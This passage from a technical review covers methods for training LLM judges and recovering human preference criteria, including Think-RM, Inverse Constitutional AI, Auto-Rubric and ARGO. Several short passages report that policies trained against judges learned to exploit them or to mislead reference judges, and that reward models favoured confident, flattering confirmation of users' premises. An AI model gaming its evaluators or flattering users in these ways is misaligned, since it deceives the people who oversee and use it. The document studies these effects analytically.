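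Think-RM begins with imitation. For each pair, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B wrote ten long rationales, and the team kept the longest one that reached the recorded choice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these and then applied a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes eight rationales for the same pair. Each one earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the person's choice and 0 if not, and training favours the rationales that beat the group's average:

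$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\hat\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rationale $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\hat\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If two of the eight rationales match, each gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.62 and the other six get −0.54 each. If all eight match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

The table shows the accuracy of judges trained on the same pairs. HelpSteer3 has human labels, and its prompts are similar to the training prompts but harder. The other two tests are further from the training data.

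| Judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5% | 65.3% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short model-written reasons | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Human-written reasons | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Think-RM | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

The human-written reasons are the closest thing here to the reasons behind the choices. On HelpSteer2, they raised accuracy by about five points over both Bradley-Terry and short model-written reasons, with rationales averaging only 98 tokens (word fragments). So people's explanations contain information that their choices alone lack. But the advantage disappeared on HelpSteer3, which suggests that part of what the judge learned was specific to HelpSteer2 or its annotators.

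Think-RM did as well as the judge trained on human reasons without any human explanations, but used about ten times as many tokens. Its gains on the unfamiliar tests came mostly on tasks that involve checking work. On RM-Bench's mathematics problems it scored 72.3%, against 59.3% for the judge trained on human reasons. On HelpSteer3's general conversations, where taste matters more, it scored 70.7%, the same as Bradley-Terry. In a version that also predicted the strength of each preference, the judge trained on human reasons beat Think-RM on HelpSteer2, 78.1% to 76.7%.

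The selection of training data is also a problem. Hong and colleagues discarded every pair for which none of QwQ's ten verdicts matched the human choice, leaving about 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Some of the discarded pairs were surely labelling mistakes, but in others people must have applied a standard that QwQ didn't, and a method for uncovering implicit criteria should learn from those cases. The judge's instructions also listed its criteria in advance, as in the 2024 experiments.

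### Right verdicts for other reasons

Training rewards only the verdict, so testing whether a model has learned people's reasons means comparing its rationales with what people wrote. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, asked the judge models for their reasons, and had another language model match the two lists one to one. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that a judge also gave.

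In one case, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotator preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B omitted the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3's explanation included three of the four points. o3-mini's included none of them and instead cited B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label as strengths. Across 19 models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4.

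Training on verdicts alone lowered one judge's consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The team then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human points, so that a judge needed both to be rewarded. Consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the 0.24 it had before training. The judge's accuracy on JudgeBench was also higher with the combined reward (82.0%) than with the verdict-only one (75.7%).

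Binghai Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The phrase usually describes a model that hides its aims from its developers, and the results don't show this. A low match between the judge's reasons and the human lists doesn't necessarily mean the judge's reasons are wrong, since two people may prefer the same answer for different good reasons. The fall in the match during training is harder to explain this way, because the human lists stayed the same while the judge's reasons moved away from them.

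*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off. Training a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with an unsound reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The paper's standard for a sound reason relies less on human explanations, though, because Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference explanations. It summarised annotators' comments where these existed and otherwise invented a justification for the label.

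*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores rationales without reference explanations. The score depends on whether a rationale's claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether it supports its verdict. When the researchers changed an important point in an answer, a Llama judge trained this way updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% before training. This training makes rationales more responsive to the evidence, but it moves away from learning people's criteria, because the researchers set the weights themselves, giving correctness 40% for coding and science questions and 30% for general ones. They also concede that a well-supported rationale may not reflect how the judge reached its decision.

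### When a policy trains against the judge

All of these accuracies were measured on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, training keeps shifting the language model's answers toward those the judge rates higher, and the model, known as the *policy*, soon produces text unlike anything the judge was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge is also better to train against. Lile and Rafailov had also worked on the 2024 paper.

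The experiments used creative writing, where no answer key exists. The original labels came from Reddit and marked which of two stories on the same prompt had received more votes. A 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge learned to predict these labels with 79% accuracy on held-out pairs, and its verdicts then became the labels for smaller judges. Some of these gave only a verdict, like GenRM, while others wrote reasoning first and learned through GRPO. For a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, STaR raised agreement with Gold from 60.0% to only 60.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

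On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size. The team then used each judge to train policies. A policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and a DPO update pushed the policy towards it. Gold rated the policies' stories on the Elo scale. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, which means winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

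The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, a policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from Gold, which the judge had learned to imitate, fell from 803 to 501. The ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. Training the judge further could also lead to a worse policy. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

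These results do not prove that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method and a high Gold rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

A judge's accuracy seems to be a poor guide to the quality of the policies it trains, and the soundness of its reasons may be a better one. Among a small set of judges, Lai and colleagues found that verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated weakly with policy quality (0.37), while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated strongly (0.95). Because Gemini supplied the standard of soundness, the second figure may partly measure how closely a judge resembles a strong model.

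*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning judges did better than verdict-only judges, the opposite of Raychev and colleagues' ranking. Policies trained by verdict-only judges soon learned to exploit them, while those trained by reasoning judges earned high ratings from the reference judge. But they earned those ratings with answers that misled the reference judge, and the same strategy also misled other LLM judges.

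The two studies may disagree because of their reference judges. Yixin Liu's team used a reasoning model as the reference, and their smaller judges needed to learn from its written reasoning to do well. Gold, the reference in the other study, gives only verdicts. In each study, the judges that worked like the reference won, so the rankings may reflect that resemblance more than the quality of the policies' writing. Neither comparison included human ratings of the policies' answers. Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, one from each kind of policy, and it chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of them.

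## How can one written rubric be recovered from many choices?

Unlike a rationale, which explains a single choice, a reusable rubric has to account for thousands. Several research teams have searched for one by adding candidate rubrics to the prompt of a fixed LLM judge, then having it choose the better option in pairs that people have already judged.

*Reconstruction accuracy* measures how often the judge agrees with people. If $y_i$ is the recorded choice on pair $i$, and $\hat y_i(R)$ is the judge's verdict after reading rubric $R$, then over $n$ pairs

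$$\text{RA}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i(R) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose people have compared 100 pairs of comforting messages, and a judge with the rubric "prefer the message that acknowledges the loss" matches 71 of their choices. That is less impressive if the same judge matches 70 of them with no rubric at all. Language models learn a great deal about common preferences in training, so a high score may owe little to the rubric. The judge's score without a rubric is the figure to compare it with.

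A sentence can't change by tiny amounts, as a network's parameters do in training, so each method needs some other way to search. Three methods differ in what they try to match and how they choose among candidates:

| | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | recorded choices | recorded choices | a reward model's probabilities |
| Source of candidates | a language model explains each pair | the same, with retries when the explanation fails | a language model trained to write whole rubrics |
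| Basis for selection | correct votes minus incorrect votes | variety of meaning | agreement with the reward model |
| Data | 9 to 324 pairs in most experiments | 70 pairs | pairs scored by a reward model that learned from far more |
| Result | three to five short principles | about 60 criteria, condensed under five headings | one long rubric, sometimes with a scoring scheme |

### Five steps from choices to principles

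Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces preferences. Findeis and colleagues reverse this in Inverse Constitutional AI, starting with preferences $p_o$ and looking for a constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_M(c)$ are the choices a language model $M$ makes after reading the constitution, and agreement is reconstruction accuracy. Without the length cap, the most accurate constitution could list every pair with its label.

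Nobody can test every possible list, so the algorithm builds one in five steps:

1. Generate: a language model reads one pair and its label and proposes rules, each of ten words or fewer, that could explain the choice. One prompt asks for any difference between the answers. Another asks for faults, so that the pool also covers cases where people reward bad traits.
2. Cluster: an embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
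3. Subsample: the algorithm keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. Test: the language model applies each remaining rule to each pair, voting for one answer or marking the rule as irrelevant.
5. Filter: the algorithm drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$.

The ranking favours broad rules over reliable ones. Out of 100 pairs, a rule that votes correctly on 38 and incorrectly on 22 scores 16, while a rule that votes on only 12 pairs and gets them all right scores 12. A preference for offers of coffee would matter in so few pairs of a general dataset that the 10% threshold would remove it. The list also can't include a criterion that the language model never proposes, as in the study of chatbot memories.

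### Tests with known answers

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. One follows arbitrary tastes in pets, T-shirt colours and ice cream. Another follows standards that the judge already holds, preferring true, helpful and polite answers, and the third reverses those labels. The scores are averages over six runs:

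| Synthetic dataset | Judge alone | Judge with constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary standards | 100% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary standards, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The team tested each constitution on the same pairs that had produced it, so these results show only that the algorithm can find a rule already present in the data. On the arbitrary tastes, constitutions with one principle scored 52%, those with three scored 75% and those with five scored 87%. Three rules had generated the labels, but the algorithm needed five principles because some of them overlapped.

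The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the constitutions it prints favour blue. The best of them matched 29 of the 30 pairs, which would hardly be possible if ten labels favoured green. The labels therefore probably favoured blue, which would mean that the paper misstates its own rule and the extracted constitution describes the data more accurately.

### Why the labels had to be flipped

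The team then used AlpacaEval, in which four people labelled each of 648 pairs. The team took the majority choice for each pair, wrote a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the choices without the constitution and 68.5% with it.

A gain was unlikely here because GPT-4o had probably already learned preferences much like the annotators' in training, so a principle such as "prefer practical examples" added little. Some labels were also unpredictable because the team broke ties among the four annotators at random. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a short constitution may even hurt by drawing the judge's attention away from subtler qualities it would otherwise consider.

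Every label was flipped to separate the constitution's effect from GPT-4o's default preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 26.9% of the flipped choices without the constitution and 66.4% with it. In a larger experiment, with 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 33.8% to 61.5%. The extra pairs did not produce a higher score, though the two test sets differed.

The flipped test is good evidence that a written constitution can override a judge's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm recovers particular criteria, because simply reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts, with no constitution, scored higher, at 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can put the model into an "opposite persona" that also affects pairs the principles don't cover. If so, the constitution may have worked mainly by making the judge prefer worse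 answers.

The result also depended on which model used the constitution. With the same constitutions from 65 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved only from 35.9% to 39.5%. With the team's best constitution, two Claude models reached 59% and 60%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

Still, the written principles needed little data. A small reward model that the team fine-tuned on the same 65 pairs reached only 38.5%, and 50% after training on the larger set. This test was hard for the reward model because its earlier training contradicted every flipped label.

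Checking rules against the choices was essential. Replacing the testing and filtering steps with a random pick cut accuracy from 86.7% to 51.7% on the arbitrary tastes and from 66.4% to 40.8% on flipped AlpacaEval. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any choice, and many of those reasons fail on other pairs. Removing duplicates mattered less, and keeping them raised accuracy on flipped AlpacaEval from 66.4% to 70.0%, perhaps because repetition helped overcome the judge's own preferences.

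### Biases, individuals and groups

On the original AlpacaEval labels, half of the constitutions contained a principle favouring redundant or verbose answers. The annotators probably didn't intend to reward redundancy. One of the generation prompts is a request for faults, so a preference for detailed answers can be recorded in the constitution as a preference for repetition.

Wording of this kind can still point to a bias worth measuring. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The pairs came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on answers), and PRISM (conversations on values and controversial topics with a diverse group of annotators). Preferring the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. Preferring a numbered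 list matched 73.4% on AlpacaEval but was relevant to only 12% of its pairs. Results for preferring neutrality over information differed between datasets, matching 58.0% of the relevant choices on PRISM but only 40.8% on Chatbot Arena.

The same algorithm can describe one person's preferences. The team chose two Chatbot Arena users with different tastes and used it to write a constitution of three principles for each. GPT-4o matched ten of the first user's 12 votes without the constitution and about 11 on average with it. For the second user, it matched eight of nine votes without the constitution and an average of eight and a half with it. Each user's constitution did worse on the other user's votes. But the gains amount to one vote or less, and the team had too few votes to set any aside for testing. One principle was to prefer context about the word "plagiarism", which reflects a single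 conversation rather than a person's taste.

The team studied two groups of PRISM annotators born in different regions. Group A favoured the model Mistral-7b more than other annotators did, and Group B disliked Llama-2-7b more than others did.

| Judge (GPT-4o) | Group A's 30 choices | Group B's 80 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Group A's constitution | 77.2% | 37.9% |
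| Group B's constitution | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Group A's principles repeatedly favor concise answers, and Group B's often favor more detail. This doesn't establish that people in one region like brevity, because the team used only pairs in which Group A had chosen Mistral-7b. Any habit that set Mistral's answers apart would look like a reason for choosing them. The team also had no separate pairs for testing these constitutions.

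In an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the algorithm wrote constitutions from 100 choices of each kind. These beat the judge's default verdicts on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. Constitutions written for one kind transferred poorly to the other, as expected, since a harmless answer sometimes has to refuse a request for help.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved on the original algorithm in every setting it tested, and found that adding the strength of each preference to the prompt helped. Common preference datasets in which the two answers differ only subtly remained difficult. Developers need the most help with these datasets, because it is already obvious why people prefer a polite answer to a rude one.

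### Choosing criteria for variety

Inverse Constitutional AI tests its rules only after it has collected and clustered them. Auto-Rubric, which Xie and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests criteria as soon as a language model writes them. The model, Qwen3-32B, reads a pair of answers and the recorded choice, then proposes criteria. A judge ranks the two answers by those criteria. If the ranking contradicts the recorded choice, the model receives feedback on the failure and tries again, up to ten times.

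With HelpSteer3's human labels, the criteria explained 86.1% of the pairs early on and 95.8% by the end. With UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater consistency. A language model may also be able to explain another model's choices more easily than people's choices.

This check is easy to pass because the model has the answer when it writes the criteria. For example, "prefer the message that suggests coffee" would pass on the job-loss pair. The retries still helped. On RM-Bench, a judge scored 86.1% with rubrics from a single attempt, 85.8% with unchecked revisions, and 88.1% with checked revisions. On RewardBench 2, however, unchecked revisions did almost as well as checked ones (82.0% and 82.3%).

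The criteria from many pairs go into a pool, which soon fills with near-duplicates. To pick a varied subset, Auto-Rubric turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the *coding rate* of a set $R$:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the team set to 0.5. The determinant grows when the embeddings point in different directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a copy of it leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. Adding a copy of either criterion to that pair lowers the rate to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria.

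The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most. It processes ten pairs at a time and stops after two batches in a row add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs, about 1.5% of the data, and had selected roughly 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, thorough coverage, and fidelity to the tone and context of the conversation.

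Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of standards governs human preferences. The stopping rule can't establish this, because the coding rate depends only on what the criteria mean, not on the choices. A levelled-off rate shows that the language model had run out of new criteria to propose. The rate would still level off if annotators cared about something the model never proposed.

Auto-Rubric differs from Inverse Constitutional AI mainly in how it filters criteria. Inverse Constitutional AI counts a criterion's correct votes across the whole dataset, while Auto-Rubric checks a criterion only against the pair that produced it and then selects for variety, using coding rate. On RewardBench 2, the judge scored 75.6% with no rubric, 79.1% with randomly selected criteria, and 82.3% with criteria selected by coding rate, so random selection delivered more than half of the gain.

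### What 70 pairs can buy

Xie and colleagues gave their rubric to several judges and compared it with a rerun of Inverse Constitutional AI and with a general evaluation prompt that people had written for another test, Arena-Hard. The scores are for RewardBench 2:

| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
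| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 86.9% |

The paper emphasises the first row, where Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with a rubric from 70 pairs. That beat the 78.2% scored by a Skywork reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs. This comparison overstates the rubric's advantage. A Skywork model of the same size built on Llama scored 86.5%, and Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, improved only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric amplifies a judge's ability rather than replacing it.

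The comparison between learned and handwritten rubrics is more relevant to implicit criteria. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the handwritten Arena-Hard prompt did slightly better on this test than either learned rubric, without using any preference data. Averaged over four tests with the same judge, however, Auto-Rubric scored 3.3 points higher than that prompt. Its average lead over Inverse Constitutional AI was 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B but only 0.1 with Qwen3-8B, and it trailed by a point with Qwen3-14B.

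These figures don't measure how accurately the rubrics reconstruct the annotators' criteria, because the tests don't include those annotators' choices. A rubric could raise a judge's score by making it check facts and instructions, whether or not HelpSteer3's annotators checked them. Rubrics from HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback were about equally useful, averaging 86.3% and 85.1% with Qwen3-32B. Xie and colleagues present this similarity as robustness, but HelpSteer3's choices came from people and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, so the method may be missing whatever is particular to people's choices.

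In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) extracted rubrics from 1,000 pairs in each of four preference datasets and had three judges use them to predict up to 3,000 other choices from the same dataset. Inverse Constitutional AI scored 67.5% on average and Auto-Rubric 68.7%. AgentEval, which writes a rubric from a description of the task and uses no preferences, scored 68.2%. In this test, rubrics extracted from recorded choices predicted people's preferences about as well as rubrics written without them.

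Roy and colleagues also found that, on UltraFeedback, an average of only 3% of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria were relevant to each prompt, which is less than one criterion. Most of the judge's accuracy must have come from something other than these criteria. Xie and colleagues report that their headings could distinguish the two answers in 72% to 98% of pairs, so the 20 criteria in the Amazon test may have been narrower than those headings.

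The Amazon team's own method first ranked criteria by how often they distinguished the two answers, which gave 65.0% accuracy. A criterion such as length can distinguish most pairs even if the longer answer wins only half the time. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised accuracy to 68.6%. With the smallest of the three judges, even this improved rubric did worse than no rubric.

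### A list is not yet a decision

Suppose a constitution has three principles: prefer the message that acknowledges the loss, the one that offers practical help, and the shorter one. If the coffee message wins on the first two but is longer, a majority vote of the principles selects it. A judge who puts brevity first would select the breezy message and would also be following the constitution.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, measured how much the results depend on how a constitution is applied. They ran Inverse Constitutional AI with six language models on each of three datasets, selected 30 principles each time, and applied them in different ways. An LLM judge that read the whole list matched 64.5% of held-out choices on average, while a majority vote of the principles matched 60.7%. Given the same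 constitution, the two methods agreed with each other on only 73.4% of the pairs.

The judge's higher score may partly reflect standards that aren't in the constitution. The majority vote, which uses only the principles, scored 69.5% on the pairs they were derived from and almost nine points lower on new pairs. The judge's score fell by only two points. Many of the principles, such as one that favoured more specific hashtags, were too narrow to apply to new pairs, and the judge could ignore those and use its own standards for a good answer.

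Better principles reduced the difference. A revised method, ICAI+, gives the language model examples where a middling principle succeeded and failed, and the model rewrites the principle. A typical rewritten principle is to follow numerical limits exactly unless that would introduce errors or leave out something important. With these principles, majority voting reached 64.6% accuracy and the judge 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs. A developer could therefore use the vote, which anyone can follow, and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

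Models still interpreted the principles differently after rewriting. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time, barely more than the 72.2% for the original principles. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when it applied the original principles twice. Clifford and colleagues conclude that reconstruction accuracy depends on both the constitution and whatever applies it. Quite different constitutions can also score about the same, so it is unclear whether any of them contains the standards people used.

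### Writing a rubric to match a reward model

A reward model has learned from far more choices than a prompt could hold. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, therefore searched for a rubric that reproduces the preferences of a reward model. Their method, developed at OpenAI, is called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It looks for the rubric $R$ that minimises

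$$\mathbb{E}_{x,A,B}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(A \succ B \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_R(A \succ B \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability of preferring answer A and $P_R$ is the probability from a judge that has read the rubric. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they match.

This objective uses the reward model's confidence, which a count of correct verdicts discards. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance. The penalty is 0.11 for a judge that gives A 50% and 0.46 for one that gives it 27%. A judge that gives A 99% gets a penalty of 0.67, even though it picks the same answer as the reward model. The best rubric must therefore also lead the judge to give probabilities near 50% where the reward model does.

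ARGO trains a language model to write such rubrics. In each round, the model writes several candidates, which may contain any criteria and any scoring scheme. A judge applies each candidate to a set of pairs, and the candidate's score is how well the judge agrees with the reward model. A reinforcement learning update then makes the model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones, and feedback on what worked and what failed is added to its prompt for the next round. ARGO scores whole rubrics, so it can reward criteria that work well together, whereas the other two methods assemble their rubrics from explanations of single pairs.

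The OpenAI team applied ARGO to two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In the rubric for ordinary users, the first two headings were relevance to the request and concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and names. Accuracy came fourth, and the rubric described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present. According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to give higher scores to answers that accepted and confidently confirmed the user's premise, and lower scores to answers that refused to guess.

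The experts' rubric began with giving exactly the requested answer, without menus of options or unrequested tips. Factual accuracy came second, and the rubric penalised invented details and claims to have done things the model could not do, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the ordinary users' preferences could make a model more flattering and more likely to state errors confidently.

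The contrast is plausible, but it doesn't isolate a difference between two kinds of people. The groups saw different prompts and answers, as the OpenAI team acknowledges, and ordinary users may have asked for lists and code more often. The rubrics also describe two reward models, which may have exaggerated or distorted the preferences they learned.

A reward model is still easier to imitate than people are. For the ordinary users, ARGO's rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs when trained on the reward model's labels, compared with about 64% when trained on the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which gives the search a clearer target.

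The 12-point gap doesn't mean that the first set of rubrics describes people better. Elsewhere in their report, the team measures accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they did so here, the rubrics trained on its labels had an advantage. If they instead scored each set on its own kind of label, the users' less consistent choices would have been harder to predict. In smoothing out users' mistakes, a reward model may also remove real differences between them.

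ARGO was more clearly useful on web pages, where it extracted a rubric from a reward model trained on human comparisons of how pages looked. Content, layout and typography had the most weight, and usability and reliable operation had less. In one pair, the reward model gave a higher score to the better-looking page even though some of its buttons were broken. The raters weren't at fault, since they had been judging appearance, but a developer who used the score as a general measure of web pages would train a model to neglect whether buttons work. The rubric makes this problem easy to see, and the developer can fix it by adding a separate test of whether the page works.

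### What the search leaves to the judge

The experts' rubric changed a lot over about 1,000 training steps. Early versions had elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 if an answer invented a citation. Later versions weighted each criterion, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The final versions dropped most of the caps and weights and let the judge decide how to combine the criteria, and accuracy on held-out pairs improved.

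Sodhi and colleagues describe this as a helpful simplification, because judges easily misapplied the earlier rules. But it also made the rubric a less complete explanation. As in the work of Clifford and colleagues, the rubric lists the criteria and leaves the judge to decide how to trade them off. A reader of the final rubric can learn that brevity and accuracy both count, but not how much weight the reward model gives to each.

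Searching for an accurate rubric can also pick up scoring habits that have nothing to do with quality. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned a judge's rubric to people's ratings on HelpSteer2 using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies parts of a text and keeps the better versions. The search optimised rank correlation, a measure of how similarly the judge and the raters ordered the answers. The resulting rubric included an instruction to "default high". This may help the judge use the scale as the raters did, but it doesn't describe what makes one answer better than another.

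A single rubric also has to serve every prompt in its domain. Sodhi and colleagues call this a limitation of ARGO because sales reports and legal documents need different standards. They suggest adding criteria for each prompt. They also don't know whether editing a rubric would remove an unwanted preference from a model trained on it. A developer could delete the line that allows minor inaccuracies, but the judge might still not penalize them, or the model might learn another way to be rewarded for confident errors. Testing this would require training models on both versions of the rubric and comparing their behavior.

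## Can the dimensions be found statistically?

A rubric search can test only the criteria that a language model proposes. Movva and colleagues avoid this limit by using a sparse autoencoder to find how paired answers differ before a language model names the differences. They then use a regression to find which differences predict people's choices.

*Measurable preferences* are the ways in which a dataset's paired answers differ. *Expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which answer people chose. If a dataset consists of messages to people who have lost their jobs, all from a model that always ends with an offer of coffee, readers may care a great deal about the offer. But their choices can't reveal this criterion, however many pairs the model produces, because both messages in every pair include the offer.

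### From two texts to 32 features

An embedding model from OpenAI represents each answer as 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$. This list contains information about how the answers differ, but a person couldn't interpret any single number in it.

The sparse autoencoder makes the list readable. It is a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Leaving out constant terms, the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces 32 features $z$, a filter sets all but the strongest to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ reconstructs the original difference from what remains:

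$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, e_\Delta\big), \qquad \hat e_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\, z, \qquad \text{minimising } \|e_\Delta - \hat e_\Delta\|^2$$

The network can use only four features per pair on average, so it does best when each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs. It learns these features without using people's choices. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that quality. The coffee message and the breezy one might differ by +1.8 on acknowledging feelings, +0.9 on concrete help and −1.2 on informality, with zeros for the other 29 features.

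GPT-5 names a feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is very active and describing what distinguishes the answers. The team repeats this with different pairs to get five candidate names. GPT-5-mini then tests each name on 300 other pairs, marking which answer in each pair fits the name better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values is the name's *fidelity*. The team keeps the best name for each feature and discards the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

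Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, and 18 of those were distinct. Average fidelity was 0.33, so a name usually describes only part of what activates its feature. Movva and colleagues accept this and advise developers to read the underlying pairs before relying on a name.

The last step brings in the choices, with one logistic regression per feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big)$$

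Here $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including it stops a feature from getting credit merely because longer answers tend to win. The team rescales each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so if $\beta_j$ is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to 60%. The formula also shows why the coffee can't be measured. If $z_j$ is zero in every pair, so is $\beta_j z_j$, and a $\beta_j$ of 0 fits the data as well as a $\beta_j$ of 5.

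### What a dataset can measure

Annotators for two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM collected answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. The autoencoder found quite different features in the two datasets. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage at all with a question about abortion or religion, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they stress tradition, technology, luxury or social justice.

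This check needs only the answers, so developers can run it before paying for any labels. If they want to learn how people weigh tradition against novelty, and no feature resembling tradition appears, they should probably generate different answers first.

The team chooses the number of features, though, so it is little evidence of how many criteria people have. Raising it from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features the autoencoder found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. Across the seven datasets, using 128 didn't predict people's choices any better, so the team kept 32.

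The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before the analysis. People might choose most of those answers for their correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. The results therefore cover conversations where taste and judgment matter, and can't show how people weigh accuracy against style.

### How much the features explain

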